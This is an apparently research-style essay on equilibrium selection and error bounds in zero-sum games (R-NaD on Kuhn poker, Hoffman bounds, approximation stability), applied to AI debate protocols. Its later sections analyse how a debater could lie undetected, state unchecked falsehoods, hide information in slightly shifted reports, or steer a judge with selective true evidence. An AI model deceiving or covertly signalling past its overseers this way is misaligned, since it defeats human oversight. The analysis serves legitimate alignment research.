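A learning algorithm that converges in Kuhn poker has to end up somewhere in this family. *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) studied where regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) ends up. R-NaD is the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego at master level. R-NaD penalizes KL divergence from a reference policy and periodically resets that policy to the player's current strategy, so it can reach an equilibrium of the original game.

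The study is tabular, meaning it stores a separate probability for every action in every situation, with no neural network. It computes all payoffs exactly, without random sampling. Leal ran R-NaD for 15,000 steps on Kuhn poker and four small matrix games, starting from uniform play and a uniform reference policy that the algorithm updated every 60 steps. Every final duality gap was at most 3 × 10⁻¹².

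Leal expected R-NaD to find the equilibrium with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a strategy spreads its probability over the available actions. This is also the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from uniform play. R-NaD found it in the matrix games but not in Kuhn poker, where it settled on a bluffing probability of 0.180 (α = 0.54) instead of the maximum-entropy equilibrium's 0.201.

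The paper explains this displacement with two quantities. One is the shortfall in entropy, δ, which has nothing to do with the payoff loss called δ in the three-statement game. The other is κ, the curvature of the entropy at its peak as the bluff rate varies along the family. Near a smooth peak, entropy falls off with the square of the distance, so δ ≈ ½ κ · (displacement)², and therefore

displacement ≈ √(2δ/κ).

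In Kuhn poker, δ is 0.00083 and κ is 4.0, which gives a displacement of 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0205. Entropy is so flat near its maximum that R-NaD reached 99.7 percent of the maximum even though its bluff rate was off by a tenth.

To see whether the displacement would go away, Leal repeated the experiment at 15 regularization strengths, of which these are six.

| τ | Bluff rate | Displacement | Duality gap |
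|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1785 | 0.0222 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.1802 | 0.0205 | about 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.1841 | 0.0167 | about 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.1893 | 0.0115 | about 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.1891 | 0.0117 | about 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.0031 | 0.1977 | 0.11 |

The displacement roughly halves as τ falls from 0.80 to 0.18, then rises slightly. At τ = 0.10 the penalty is too weak to stabilize learning and the players cycle without converging, so the low bluff rate in the last row does not reflect a choice of equilibrium.

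Leal concludes that the displacement is a removable artifact, not a bias in R-NaD's equilibrium selection. Across the 14 stable runs, the displacement grows as the shortfall to the power 0.50, which matches the formula, and Leal treats this as evidence against a bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both quantities come from the same bluff rate and the formula holds for any equilibrium close enough to the peak, so the exponent would be near one half with or without a bias. The displacement also shrinks as τ falls, which is better evidence. But the smallest displacement in the sweep was 0.0115, and the claim that it would reach zero is, as Leal acknowledges, an extrapolation.

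The paper is a single-author preprint, and it conjectures the general rule that R-NaD selects the maximum-entropy equilibrium when its starting policy and reference policy are both uniform. Readers need to trust the paper much less on whether these strategies are equilibria, because they can check each one against the family above.

The most telling result on the relation between exploitability and bluffing appears among the paper's limitations. From ten random starting strategies, R-NaD reached strategies that were all exact equilibria to within 4 × 10⁻¹², with bluff rates between 0.057 and 0.258. The runs cannot be distinguished by their duality gaps, although the highest bluff rate is more than four times the lowest.

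The probability of bluffing also depends on the algorithm. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compares R-NaD with several alternatives, including CFR+, whose output is an average of its strategies during training. In Kuhn poker, CFR+ bluffed with probability 0.068 and had a duality gap of about 0.01. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's past average, ended with a bluffing probability of 0.203.

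A developer can also choose the bluff rate through the reference policy. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026), Leal started the reference policy at various target equilibria, and R-NaD's bluff rate in Kuhn poker missed the target by 0.0056 on average. Leal also tested a broader form of the conjecture, in which R-NaD selects the equilibrium closest in KL divergence to whatever reference policy it has. With fixed reference policies that were not equilibria, the prediction was off by 0.030 on average, so the rule is at best approximate in Kuhn poker.

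### Equal exploitability, unequal results

Every α earns −1/18 against a best-responding opponent, but real opponents make mistakes. Suppose the second player follows the Nash strategy except for always betting a 2 after a check. If the first player holds a 1, this makes no difference, since the first player folds and loses the one chip that a showdown would have cost. If the first player has checked a 3, however, the first player calls and wins two chips instead of one. The deal of 3 against 2 comes up one time in six, and the first player checks the 3 with probability 1 − α. The first player's expected payoff is therefore

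−1/18 + (1 − α)/6.

At α = 0, the first player wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand, although they would lose on average if both players played perfectly. At α = 1, the first player still loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because a player who always bets a 3 never profits from the opponent's mistake.

The ranking reverses if the second player's only mistake is instead to call every bet with a 1. The first player then wins an extra chip whenever they bet a 3 against a 1, which adds α/6 per hand on average.

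| Second player's only departure from Nash | Payoff at α = 0 | Payoff at α = 1/2 | Payoff at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets a 2 after a check | 1/9 | 1/36 | −1/18 |
| Always calls a bet with a 1 | −1/18 | 1/36 | 1/9 |
| Always bluffs with a 1 after a check | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |

The last row follows from the earlier calculation that a bluff with a 1 earns the second player exactly as much as a check. A second player who always bluffs is exploitable, but no strategy in the first player's Nash family exploits this. To do so, the first player would have to call more often with a 2, and would then become exploitable too.

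In Leal's comparison of algorithms, the R-NaD strategy bluffs more than the CFR+ strategy and did at least as well against second players who folded or called too often, at all 25 settings tested. The largest difference was about 0.018 chips per hand. In two matrix games, neither algorithm's strategy was better against every opponent. Bluffing more is not always better in Kuhn poker either, since the first player who bluffs least does best against an opponent who always bets when holding a 2.

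The choice of equilibrium also affects which mistakes an evaluation can detect. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker programs that exploit weak play, tests programs against a Nash policy and uses α = 1 as the "canonical choice" for the first player. A program that always bets a 2 after a check loses nothing by doing so against this policy, but would lose an extra sixth of a chip per hand against α = 0.

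### How much bluffing zero exploitability allows

Zero exploitability does limit bluffing. The first player must bet a 1 exactly a third as often as a 3, so the bluff rate cannot exceed one third. Bluffing outside this proportion lowers the player's worst-case payoff. Suppose the first player plays as at α = 0 but bets a 1 with probability β. Since this player never bets a 3, a second player holding a 2 can safely call every bet, and each bluff then loses two chips instead of the one lost by checking. The first player holds a 1 in a third of all hands, so the exploitability is β/3.

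This player would lose nothing extra against the second player's Nash strategy, which calls with a 2 just often enough that bluffing with a 1 loses one chip on average, the same as checking.

If we know only that the first player's exploitability is zero, we can conclude that the player's bluff rate is between zero and one third, and that the player bets 3s three times as often. We can't tell whether the player bluffs at all. To find out, we would have to inspect the strategy, or deal the player a 1 many times and count the bets.

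## When a small duality gap does force closeness

In Kuhn poker, a first player with very low exploitability may bluff often or never, but must play close to one of the game's many Nash strategies. Similarly, in every finite matrix game, the distance to the Nash set is at most a constant times the duality gap.

### From distance to gap

Let S be the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the payoff matrix A, which is 2 in matching pennies. Moving an amount d of probability changes the payoff against any column by at most S·d. A strategy at distance d from its player's nearest Nash strategy therefore has exploitability at most S·d.

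Add the two players' exploitabilities, and

gap(x, y) ≤ S · dist((x, y), Nash set),

where the distance of a profile is the sum of the two players' distances. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, use a version with twice the largest absolute payoff in place of S, which is never smaller than S. In matching pennies the two sides are equal, so no smaller constant than S would work for every game.

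This inequality lets a developer who knows that a debater is close to an honest Nash strategy conclude that its exploitability is low.

### From gap to distance

Developers usually need the reverse inequality, an error bound,

gap(x, y) ≥ c(A) · dist((x, y), Nash set),

with a positive constant c(A). If c(A) is 0.5, for example, a gap of 0.01 puts the profile within 0.02 of the Nash set. Every finite matrix game has such a constant, because exploitability, as a function of the strategy, has no curved parts.

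The row player's exploitability is the largest value of v − (x'A)ⱼ over all columns j. Each of these values is linear in x, so the graph of exploitability consists of finitely many flat pieces that meet at finitely many corners. In matching pennies the graph is a V with corners at the two pure strategies and the even mix. Exploitability changes linearly between them, falling from 1 for always showing heads to 0 at the even mix and rising back to 1 for always showing tails.

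Any strategy x is a weighted average of the corners of the flat piece it lies on, and its exploitability is the same weighted average of the exploitabilities at those corners. Some corners of the graph are Nash strategies, with exploitability zero. Let t be the smallest exploitability among all the other corners. If the non-Nash corners have a total weight of w in the average for x, the exploitability of x is at least w·t. Replacing those corners with any Nash strategy turns the whole average into a Nash strategy, since the Nash strategies form a convex set, and moves at most w of probability. Therefore

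distance ≤ w ≤ exploitability / t.

The column player has a similar number, and c(A) is at least the smaller of the two. In matching pennies t is 1, so the argument shows that the distance is at most the exploitability. The actual distance is half the exploitability. In the game with the subtle falsehood, t is 0.01, the amount by which the falsehood lowers the payoff.

Su and colleagues sketch this argument before turning to quantum games. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) obtains the same inequality from Hoffman's bound, a theorem that limits a point's distance from the solutions of a system of linear equations and inequalities to a constant times the amount by which the point violates the system. The Nash strategies of a matrix game are the solutions of such a system, and exploitability measures the violation.

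Both arguments require a function made of linear pieces. The function x⁴, which Su and colleagues use as an illustration, has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and is only 0.0001 at x = 0.1. As x approaches 0, the ratio of x⁴ to the distance |x| goes to zero, so no linear error bound holds.

Quantum zero-sum games have strategy sets with curved boundaries. A strategy there is a density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a probability distribution, and the set of density matrices has infinitely many extreme points. Their exploitabilities can be positive and come as close to zero as one likes, so there may be no smallest positive value t. Su and colleagues prove that every finite-dimensional quantum zero-sum game nevertheless satisfies

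dist^q ≤ K · gap

for some whole number q and some constant K, both of which depend on the game. The power makes a large difference. With K = 1, a gap of 0.0001 guarantees a distance of at most 0.0001 if q = 1, but only 0.01 if q = 2. They show that q = 1 is enough if the game has an equilibrium in which both players' matrices have full rank, which is roughly the counterpart of using every action. For the remaining games, their proof leaves open whether q = 1 always suffices.

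### How large the constant is

Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, study the best possible constant. Their condition measure κ(A) is the smallest number for which

dist((x, y), Nash set) ≤ κ(A) · gap(x, y)

holds at every profile. They use ordinary Euclidean distance, so 1/κ(A) plays the role of c(A) but can differ from it numerically. In matching pennies κ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and at a hundredth of the stakes it is about 71.

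The measure κ(A) comes from work on algorithms. Gilpin and colleagues designed a method for matrix games that reaches an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to ‖A‖ · κ(A) · log(1/ε), where ‖A‖ measures the size of the payoffs. They proved that κ(A) is always finite, but their proof gave no way to compute an upper bound. Mordukhovich and colleagues later found an exact formula. Each profile outside the Nash set has a steepest rate at which a small change of strategies can reduce the gap, and κ(A) is 1 divided by the lowest of these rates. A game therefore has a large κ if, at some profile outside the Nash set, even the steepest rate is small.

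The formula shows what κ depends on, but Mordukhovich and colleagues warn that evaluating a condition measure can be as hard as solving the original problem. A developer who can't solve a game therefore shouldn't expect to calculate how far the players are from its solutions at a given gap.

Multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes κ(A) but not the product ‖A‖ · κ(A), so making all the stakes small doesn't make a game harder for the algorithm. But the product is large if some stakes are much smaller than others, as with the blatant lie and the subtle falsehood, so no single constant works for every game even after rescaling.

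Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm in which players shift probability each round toward actions with higher payoffs, giving extra weight to the latest round. They found that in two-by-two games with a single equilibrium that uses every action, the smallest duality gap within the first T rounds shrinks roughly as 1/√T or faster, at a rate that does not depend on the game. No such rate exists for total variation distance to the equilibrium, because for any number of rounds there is a game in which every profile up to that point stays at least a fixed distance away. So no single constant converts gap into distance in all these games, since it would carry the guarantee for the gap over to the distance.

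The same problem arises when players are trained on many games at once. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* studies players whose payoff matrix changes with a context they observe. For a single fixed matrix, Hoffman's bound is enough to show that estimated equilibrium strategies approach the true Nash set. For changing contexts, the proof also needs the assumption that the constants stay bounded across the games that occur, which rules out nearly degenerate games. Debate training also involves many games, since each question has its own payoffs. Even if c(A) is positive for every question, it may have no useful lower bound across all of them.

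*Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) gives a lower bound on the constant for non-degenerate matrices, which have a single equilibrium. The proof separates strategies that often play actions the equilibrium never uses from strategies that mostly play the right actions but in the wrong proportions. In the second case, the constant depends on the smallest singular value of a matrix derived from the payoffs. This value is small if some change in the proportions barely changes any payoff.

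### Limiting the probability of bad actions

To keep a debater honest, it may be enough to limit the total probability of dishonest actions, without knowing the distance to the Nash set. Let y* be a Nash strategy for the opponent. No row earns more than v against y*, because y* holds the row player to at most v. Suppose that every action in some class, such as dishonest statements, earns at most v − γ against y*, where γ is positive. This γ is the margin of the class. If the row player's strategy x gives the class a total probability of m, then

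x'Ay* ≤ (1 − m)·v + m·(v − γ) = v − γm.

A strategy with exploitability ε earns at least v − ε against every opponent, and so also against y*. Therefore v − ε ≤ v − γm, which means

m ≤ ε/γ.

For example, if the exploitability is 0.01 and the margin is 0.2, the debater takes dishonest actions at most 5 percent of the time. If the margin is only 0.01, as with the subtle falsehood, the debater could take dishonest actions all the time at the same exploitability.

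The proof needs an equilibrium opponent because other opponents may let some actions earn more than v, which can make up for losses elsewhere. In rock-paper-scissors, scissors loses 1 against an opponent who always plays rock. The only Nash strategy still plays scissors a third of the time and recovers the losses by playing paper equally often. The inequality therefore fails for this opponent, since it would imply that a player with zero exploitability never plays scissors.

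The inequality holds for every Nash strategy of the opponent, so we can apply it to the one with the largest margin. In the checking game, where the opponent can catch a lie by checking, checking half the time and always checking are both Nash strategies for the opponent. The first gives lies a margin of zero, and the second gives them a margin of 1. With the second, the inequality limits the probability of lying to ε, and this bound is tight for that game.

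Developers rarely have an exact equilibrium opponent, but they do have the opponent y from training. They can use it if they measure the margin from the best response to y instead of from v. Let the two players' exploitabilities be ε₁ and ε₂. The best response to y earns v + ε₂, so x earns at most v + ε₂ − γm against y. It also earns at least v − ε₁. Combining the two gives

m ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂)/γ = gap/γ.

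Against an opponent who always plays rock, scissors earns 2 less than paper, the best response. If the player facing this opponent mixes evenly, the duality gap is 1, so the inequality allows scissors at most half the time. The player actually chooses it one third of the time, which is within the bound.

If ε is zero, the margin inequality forces m to be zero, so no Nash strategy uses any action in a class with a positive margin. Conversely, if no Nash strategy uses any action in a class, strict complementarity, a standard theorem of linear programming, guarantees an equilibrium opponent against whom every action in that class loses something. A developer who could prove that no Nash strategy takes a dishonest action would therefore also have a limit on dishonesty near equilibrium. However, the theorem gives no minimum for γ, and a tiny γ makes the limit useless.

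Kuhn poker has actions of both kinds. Bluffing with a 1 has a margin of zero because some Nash strategies bluff. No Nash strategy bets a 2, and against the second player's Nash strategy, betting a 2 earns a sixth of a chip less on average than checking. The first player holds a 2 in a third of all hands, so if their strategy has exploitability ε, they bet a 2 with probability at most 18ε. With an exploitability of 0.001, that probability is below 2 percent, but the player can still choose whether to bluff with a 1.

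### When the equilibrium uses every action in question

The margin inequality can't limit how a strategy divides probability among the actions that the equilibrium uses. An example is matching pennies with stakes of δ, where the row player can also resign and lose 1.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | +δ | −δ |
| Row: tails | −δ | +δ |
| Row: resign | −1 | −1 |

The only equilibrium has both players mixing evenly between heads and tails, and the value is 0. If the row player shows heads with probability p_H, shows tails with probability p_T and resigns with probability p_R, then

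exploitability = δ·|p_H − p_T| + p_R.

Resigning has a margin of 1, so a row player with exploitability ε resigns with probability at most ε. Heads and tails both earn 0 against an opponent who mixes evenly, so their margins are 0. As in matching pennies with low stakes, a player who always shows heads has exploitability δ but is at distance 1/2 from the only Nash strategy.

The constant c(A) in this game is 2δ, even though payoffs go up to 1 in absolute value. The margin inequality still gives a strong bound on the probability of resigning, whatever δ is. If heads and tails stand for two honest statements and resigning for a lie, a small exploitability guarantees that the row player is almost always honest, even if their strategy is far from equilibrium. In that case, judging by c(A) alone would overstate the risk of lying. But if tails stands for a lie, the only Nash strategy is to lie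 half the time, so being close to it would not make the row player honest.

### Approximation stability

Balcan and Braverman (2017), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, ask how close an ε-equilibrium must be to a Nash equilibrium for a given ε. They study general two-player games, where each player has a separate payoff matrix with entries between 0 and 1. They define the distance between two strategy profiles as the larger of the two players' total variation distances. A game is (ε, Δ)-approximation-stable if every ε-equilibrium is within Δ of some Nash equilibrium.

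Every game meets this condition for Δ = 1, so only smaller values of Δ are informative. In a zero-sum game, an ε-equilibrium has a duality gap of at most 2ε, so an error bound implies that the game is (ε, Δ)-approximation-stable for Δ = 2ε/c(A).

Balcan and Braverman also define a weaker condition that covers only well-supported ε-equilibria, in which every action played with positive probability must earn within ε of the best response. An ordinary ε-equilibrium limits only the average loss, so it can include a very bad action with small probability.

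They show the difference with a game in which neither player affects the other's payoff. Each player earns 1 from the first action and 1 − ε₀ from the second. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players always choose the first action. If ε is smaller than ε₀, a well-supported ε-equilibrium can't use the second action, because that action loses ε₀. The only well-supported ε-equilibrium is therefore the Nash equilibrium, and the game meets the weaker condition with Δ = 0. But a player who chooses the second action with probability ε/ε₀ loses only ε on average. If both players do this, they are in an ordinary ε-equilibrium at distance ε/ε₀ from the Nash equilibrium. With ε₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, this distance is 0.2.

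The game isn't zero-sum, but the same calculation appears in the margin inequality, with ε₀ as the margin. The inequality caps the second action's probability at ε/ε₀, which the example reaches.

Balcan and Braverman prove that a game meets the weaker condition for 2ε and Δ exactly when changing every payoff by at most ε can't create a Nash equilibrium farther than Δ from all the original ones. This matters to anyone who knows the payoffs only approximately. Zero-sum games can be very unstable in this sense. Balcan and Braverman give a two-by-two example in which changing payoffs by at most 2δ moves the equilibrium from both players always choosing one action to both always choosing the other.

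Trained policies are seldom well-supported, because they usually give every action some probability. Li and colleagues describe a game in which one player uses a bad action with a small probability ε. The profile is an ε-equilibrium, but is well-supported only if one tolerates a loss of 1, the entire range of payoffs. They also cite a method by Chen, Deng and Teng that turns any ε²/8-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium in polynomial time, but the method produces a new profile and does not make the original one well-supported.

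Balcan and Braverman show that approximation stability in constant-sum games can be checked one player at a time. If every strategy farther than Δ from its player's Nash strategies has an exploitability above α, the game is (α/2, Δ)-approximation-stable. If one such strategy has an exploitability of at most α, the game is not (α, Δ)-approximation-stable. Proving stability therefore requires ruling out strategies that are far from Nash but hard to exploit, such as always showing heads in the game with the option to resign.

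### Close to some equilibrium or to a particular one

Approximation stability allows different approximate equilibria to be near different Nash equilibria. The strong version requires every ε-equilibrium to be within Δ of the same Nash equilibrium.

Balcan and Braverman illustrate the difference with a game about meeting up. Each player can stay home and earn 1/2, or go to one of several places, such as the park or the station, and earn 1 if the other player is there and 0 otherwise. For ε below 1/6, every well-supported ε-equilibrium is within 2ε of some Nash equilibrium. But both players going to the park and both going to the station are equilibria at distance 1 from each other. No single equilibrium is close to all the others, so the strong condition fails for any useful Δ. If a zero-sum game has distant equilibria, there is a continuous range of equilibria between them, as in Kuhn poker,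 but the strong condition fails for the same reason.

A developer needs something like the strong condition to infer from a small duality gap that a strategy is close to an honest equilibrium. Even if the honest equilibrium is not the one at the centre, it is an ε-equilibrium and so lies within Δ of the centre. Every other ε-equilibrium therefore lies within 2Δ of the honest one.

Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm that estimates how strongly stable a constant-sum game is. For a chosen α, it finds a Δ such that the game meets the strong condition for α/2 and 2Δ but not for α and Δ/2. With n actions per player, the running time is n raised to a power proportional to 1/α², so for α = 0.01 the power is 10,000 times some constant. The algorithm also needs the full payoff matrix, which nobody could write down for debates in ordinary language.

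Without the strong condition, the best general guarantee comes from the triangle inequality. Let h be the honest equilibrium, and let R be the distance from h to the Nash equilibrium farthest from it. The error bound puts the profile (x, y) within gap/c(A) of some Nash equilibrium, and that equilibrium is within R of h. Therefore

dist((x, y), h) ≤ gap(x, y)/c(A) + R.

With a gap of 0.01, a c(A) of 0.5 and an R of 0.4, the profile could be up to 0.42 from honest play. More training can reduce the 0.02 that comes from the gap but need not reduce the 0.4, because the Nash equilibrium farthest from h has a gap of zero and is still at distance R from h. A larger c(A) would also reduce only the 0.02.

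R can also overstate the problem, because it includes differences in the opponent's strategy. Nash strategies are interchangeable, so we can measure the debater's distance from honest play using only the debater's own Nash strategies. In the checking game, only the opponent has more than one Nash strategy, so the width of the Nash set does not affect the guarantee for the debater.

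## Win-or-lose debate in which honesty is a dominant strategy

If honesty were the best strategy against every opponent, a developer would not need to worry about which equilibrium training finds. A debate protocol published in 2026 comes close to this, building on the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, whose main result concerns optimal play.

### What the 2018 proposal left open

Irving and colleagues proved that optimal play in a debate can settle very hard questions even if the judge can only do simple checks. The result covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One of their examples is counting the primes up to some large number. Alice, the first debater, states the total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too,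 and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge can test. If Bob plays optimally, Alice wins only if her total was right.

This requires Bob to know which half is wrong at each split. For numbers up to 2²⁰ (about a million), there are 20 splits. If Alice is off by a single prime and Bob tosses a coin at each split, he has about one chance in a million of finding the error.

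A small experiment tested nearly optimal play, using as the judge an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it classified 59.4 percent of digits correctly. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images. The liar won on the rest, so honesty was a good strategy on average but not on every image.

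Training reaches optimal play only approximately. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would find approximate equilibria and stay near them. They worried about a cycle in which debaters learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. They also hoped that debaters near an equilibrium might sometimes miss arguments but would not deliberately mislead the judge, and conceded that this was "far from a solid argument". In announcing the paper, they added that self-play had worked well for Go, but that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements in debate.

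### A debate about a majority of papers

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a protocol for a Bob who may be unable to find the flaw in Alice's argument. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, breaks her answer into subclaims, and says which of them are true. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, must turn these truth values into her answer, or she loses.
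2. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or picks one subclaim.
3. Alice breaks down that subclaim in the same way. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

In the main example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone accepts the claim if more than half of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 60 papers and Alice says that 40 of them qualify. If the assumption is not justified, at most 30 papers qualify, so at least 10 of her 40 subclaims are false. Bob can pick one of the 40 at random, without reading any of the papers, and have at least a 1/4 chance of choosing a false one.

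If Alice instead says that 31 papers qualify, one false subclaim is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob has only a 1/31 chance of finding it. The sensitivity objection prevents Alice from winning with such arguments.

### Fractional block sensitivity

To decide what counts as too sensitive, Li and colleagues use a quantity from the theory of how many questions a checker has to ask. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing the truth values of everything in it would reverse the conclusion. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

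minimize Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The stability ρ is the largest value that the protocol allows at any step, so a smaller ρ demands more robust arguments.

When Alice says that 40 of 60 papers qualify, every sensitive block contains at least 10 of the 40. A weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 and zero on the other 20 satisfies the condition, with a total of 4. No smaller total works, because a random set of 10 of the 40 papers would have an expected total weight below 1, so at least one sensitive block would have a total weight below 1.

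| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 papers qualify, and a majority is enough | 30 | 2 |
| 40 papers qualify, and a majority is enough | 10 | 4 |
| 31 papers qualify, and a majority is enough | 1 | 31 |
| All 60 papers qualify, and all 60 must | 1 | 60 |

Bob picks subclaim i with probability equal to its weight tᵢ divided by the total weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, correcting all of her false subclaims would reverse the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block and have a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice must defend a false claim in the next round, where the same argument applies. After d rounds, the claim that reaches the judge is false with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

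A limit on ρ also rules out some true answers. With ρ = 4, Alice can argue for a majority only if she claims that at least 40 papers qualify. If 35 qualify, her answer is correct, but an honest breakdown has a fractional block sensitivity of 35/5 = 7, so she loses to Bob's objection. If she falsely adds five papers, she passes the test, and a Bob who samples picks a false subclaim only one time in eight. This incentive to lie follows from the paper's rules, but the paper does not discuss it. Its guarantee for Alice applies only if she can find an honest breakdown that stays within the limit at every step.

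### What dominance adds

Li and colleagues prove that if such a breakdown exists, an honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ by following the sampling rule, whatever she does. If they repeat the debate often enough, he almost certainly catches her. Li and colleagues therefore call honest and correct play a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is optimal against every opponent. The result holds on each individual question. An earlier protocol for the same class of problems, prover-estimator debate, guarantees correct answers only on average over questions, and only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

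They expect dominance to make training much more stable and tractable. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a debater with a dominant strategy doesn't have to keep adapting as the opponent changes. The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) provides some support by proving that dominated strategies die out under a family of penalized learning rules, even if the players use different rules.

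That result applies to strategies that do worse than some alternative against every opponent, but lying in a debate does not always do worse than honesty. If Bob always picks the first subclaim, Alice can keep that subclaim true, lie about others, and win every time. Honesty is therefore only weakly dominant for her, meaning it never does worse than lying but sometimes does no better. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) notes that under standard learning dynamics, a weakly dominated strategy dies out if opponents who punish it remain common enough. So whether Alice learns to be honest depends on whether Bob keeps checking the other subclaims.

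### The cost of a lie in a single run

We now calculate how much exploitability limits wrong answers. These calculations are not in the paper. We count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and consider a question on which an honest Alice can always win, so the value of the game is 1.

A Bob who recognizes false subclaims can follow them down to the judge and defeat every wrong answer. An Alice who always answers wrongly therefore has an exploitability of 1. More generally, wrong answers have a margin of 1 against this Bob, so an Alice with exploitability ε answers wrongly with probability at most ε.

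But the protocol is meant for cases where Bob can't recognize the false subclaims, such as obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find efficiently. If Bob can only sample, the guaranteed margin falls to ρ⁻ᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/1024, so Alice can answer wrongly every time and lose only about one debate in a thousand. If we measure exploitability only against opponents who can do no better than sampling, a bound of 0.001 therefore doesn't rule out any lies. To limit wrong answers to 1 percent, the bound would have to be about 0.00001.

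In practice, a developer estimates exploitability by training the strongest Bob they can. If that Bob wins almost no debates, Alice may be honest, or her lies may be too well hidden for him to find.

### Repeating the debate

Li and colleagues restore the margin by running the protocol many times. An honest Alice wins every run, so a single loss exposes a wrong answer. They show that if the number of runs is proportional to ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question, the chance of missing a wrong answer is negligible for large n. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guarantee is as follows.

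| Runs | Chance of catching a wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,024 | 63% |
| 3,067 | 95% |
| 4,714 | 99% |

With 4,714 runs, the margin is at least 0.99, and an exploitability of 0.01 limits wrong answers to about 1 percent even if Bob only samples. The margin is the same for every question with the same ρ and d, whereas the error bounds for general matrix games have no such uniform constant.

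Each run ends with a human judgement, so this reliability requires up to 4,714 judgements per question instead of one. Checking every claim would require far more, because with 60 subclaims at each step there are 60⁵, or about 778 million, claims at the bottom of the tree. But each additional level still multiplies the number of runs by four.

No other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose that every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, that the questions at the bottom are all different, and that the only way to learn what the human thinks is to ask. Li and colleagues prove that a checker who errs with probability at most e then needs at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ judgements, including any that Bob requests. In the example, 95 percent reliability requires at least 922 judgements, compared with the 3,067 their protocol uses. The proof shows that if a checker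 asks fewer questions, some set of answers would reverse the conclusion but probably go unnoticed. They conclude that further progress requires a way of using human judgement that doesn't treat it as a black box.

Repetition also requires a very consistent judge. In the paper, the human's judgement defines the truth at the bottom of the tree, so the judge can't be wrong. If the judge instead randomly rejected one true claim in a thousand, an honest Alice would have a more than 99 percent chance of losing at least one of 4,714 runs. The designers would have to let her lose some runs, and would need more runs to tell her apart from a liar.

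### False statements that leave the verdict alone

An argument for a correct answer can also include false subclaims. Suppose that all 60 papers qualify but Alice says that only 40 do. Her answer is still correct, and her argument has a fractional block sensitivity of 4, so it passes the test. She has made 20 false statements, but Bob's sampling weights for those papers are zero because finding that more papers qualify could not overturn a majority. If Bob follows the sampling rule, he never examines those papers, however many times he repeats the debate.

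If Bob knew about the false statements, he could pick one and win. But the sampling guarantee covers only whether Alice's answer is correct. Against a Bob who samples, Alice wins as often with these 20 false statements as she would with none.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in an older protocol, where a debater reports a probability for each step of a computation and an opponent challenges inaccurate reports. Both sides estimate the probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can shift every report slightly and still win about as often as an honest one. The shifts can carry information about something the debate isn't meant to settle, and the amount of information can grow with the number of rounds.

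They also describe a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The debater would be steering the judge even though every statement might be true. To partly address the shifted reports, they let the opponent challenge the average error over the last N reports. This exposes persistent shifts about √N times smaller than a challenge to a single report would, but gives the verifier more to check.

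### A critic with nothing to gain

Alice chooses her own answer, so on any question with a suitable breakdown she can answer correctly and win with certainty. Bob's mistakes cannot raise her winnings any further, so every strategy of his has zero exploitability, even never objecting and always picking the first subclaim. Li and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their guarantee for Alice. The duality gap on such a question therefore equals Alice's exploitability, regardless of how good a critic Bob is.

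In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for debaters who must learn how the judge decides. In the worst case, the critic faces arguments that can't be refuted and loses every round, so every critic is optimal in the worst case.

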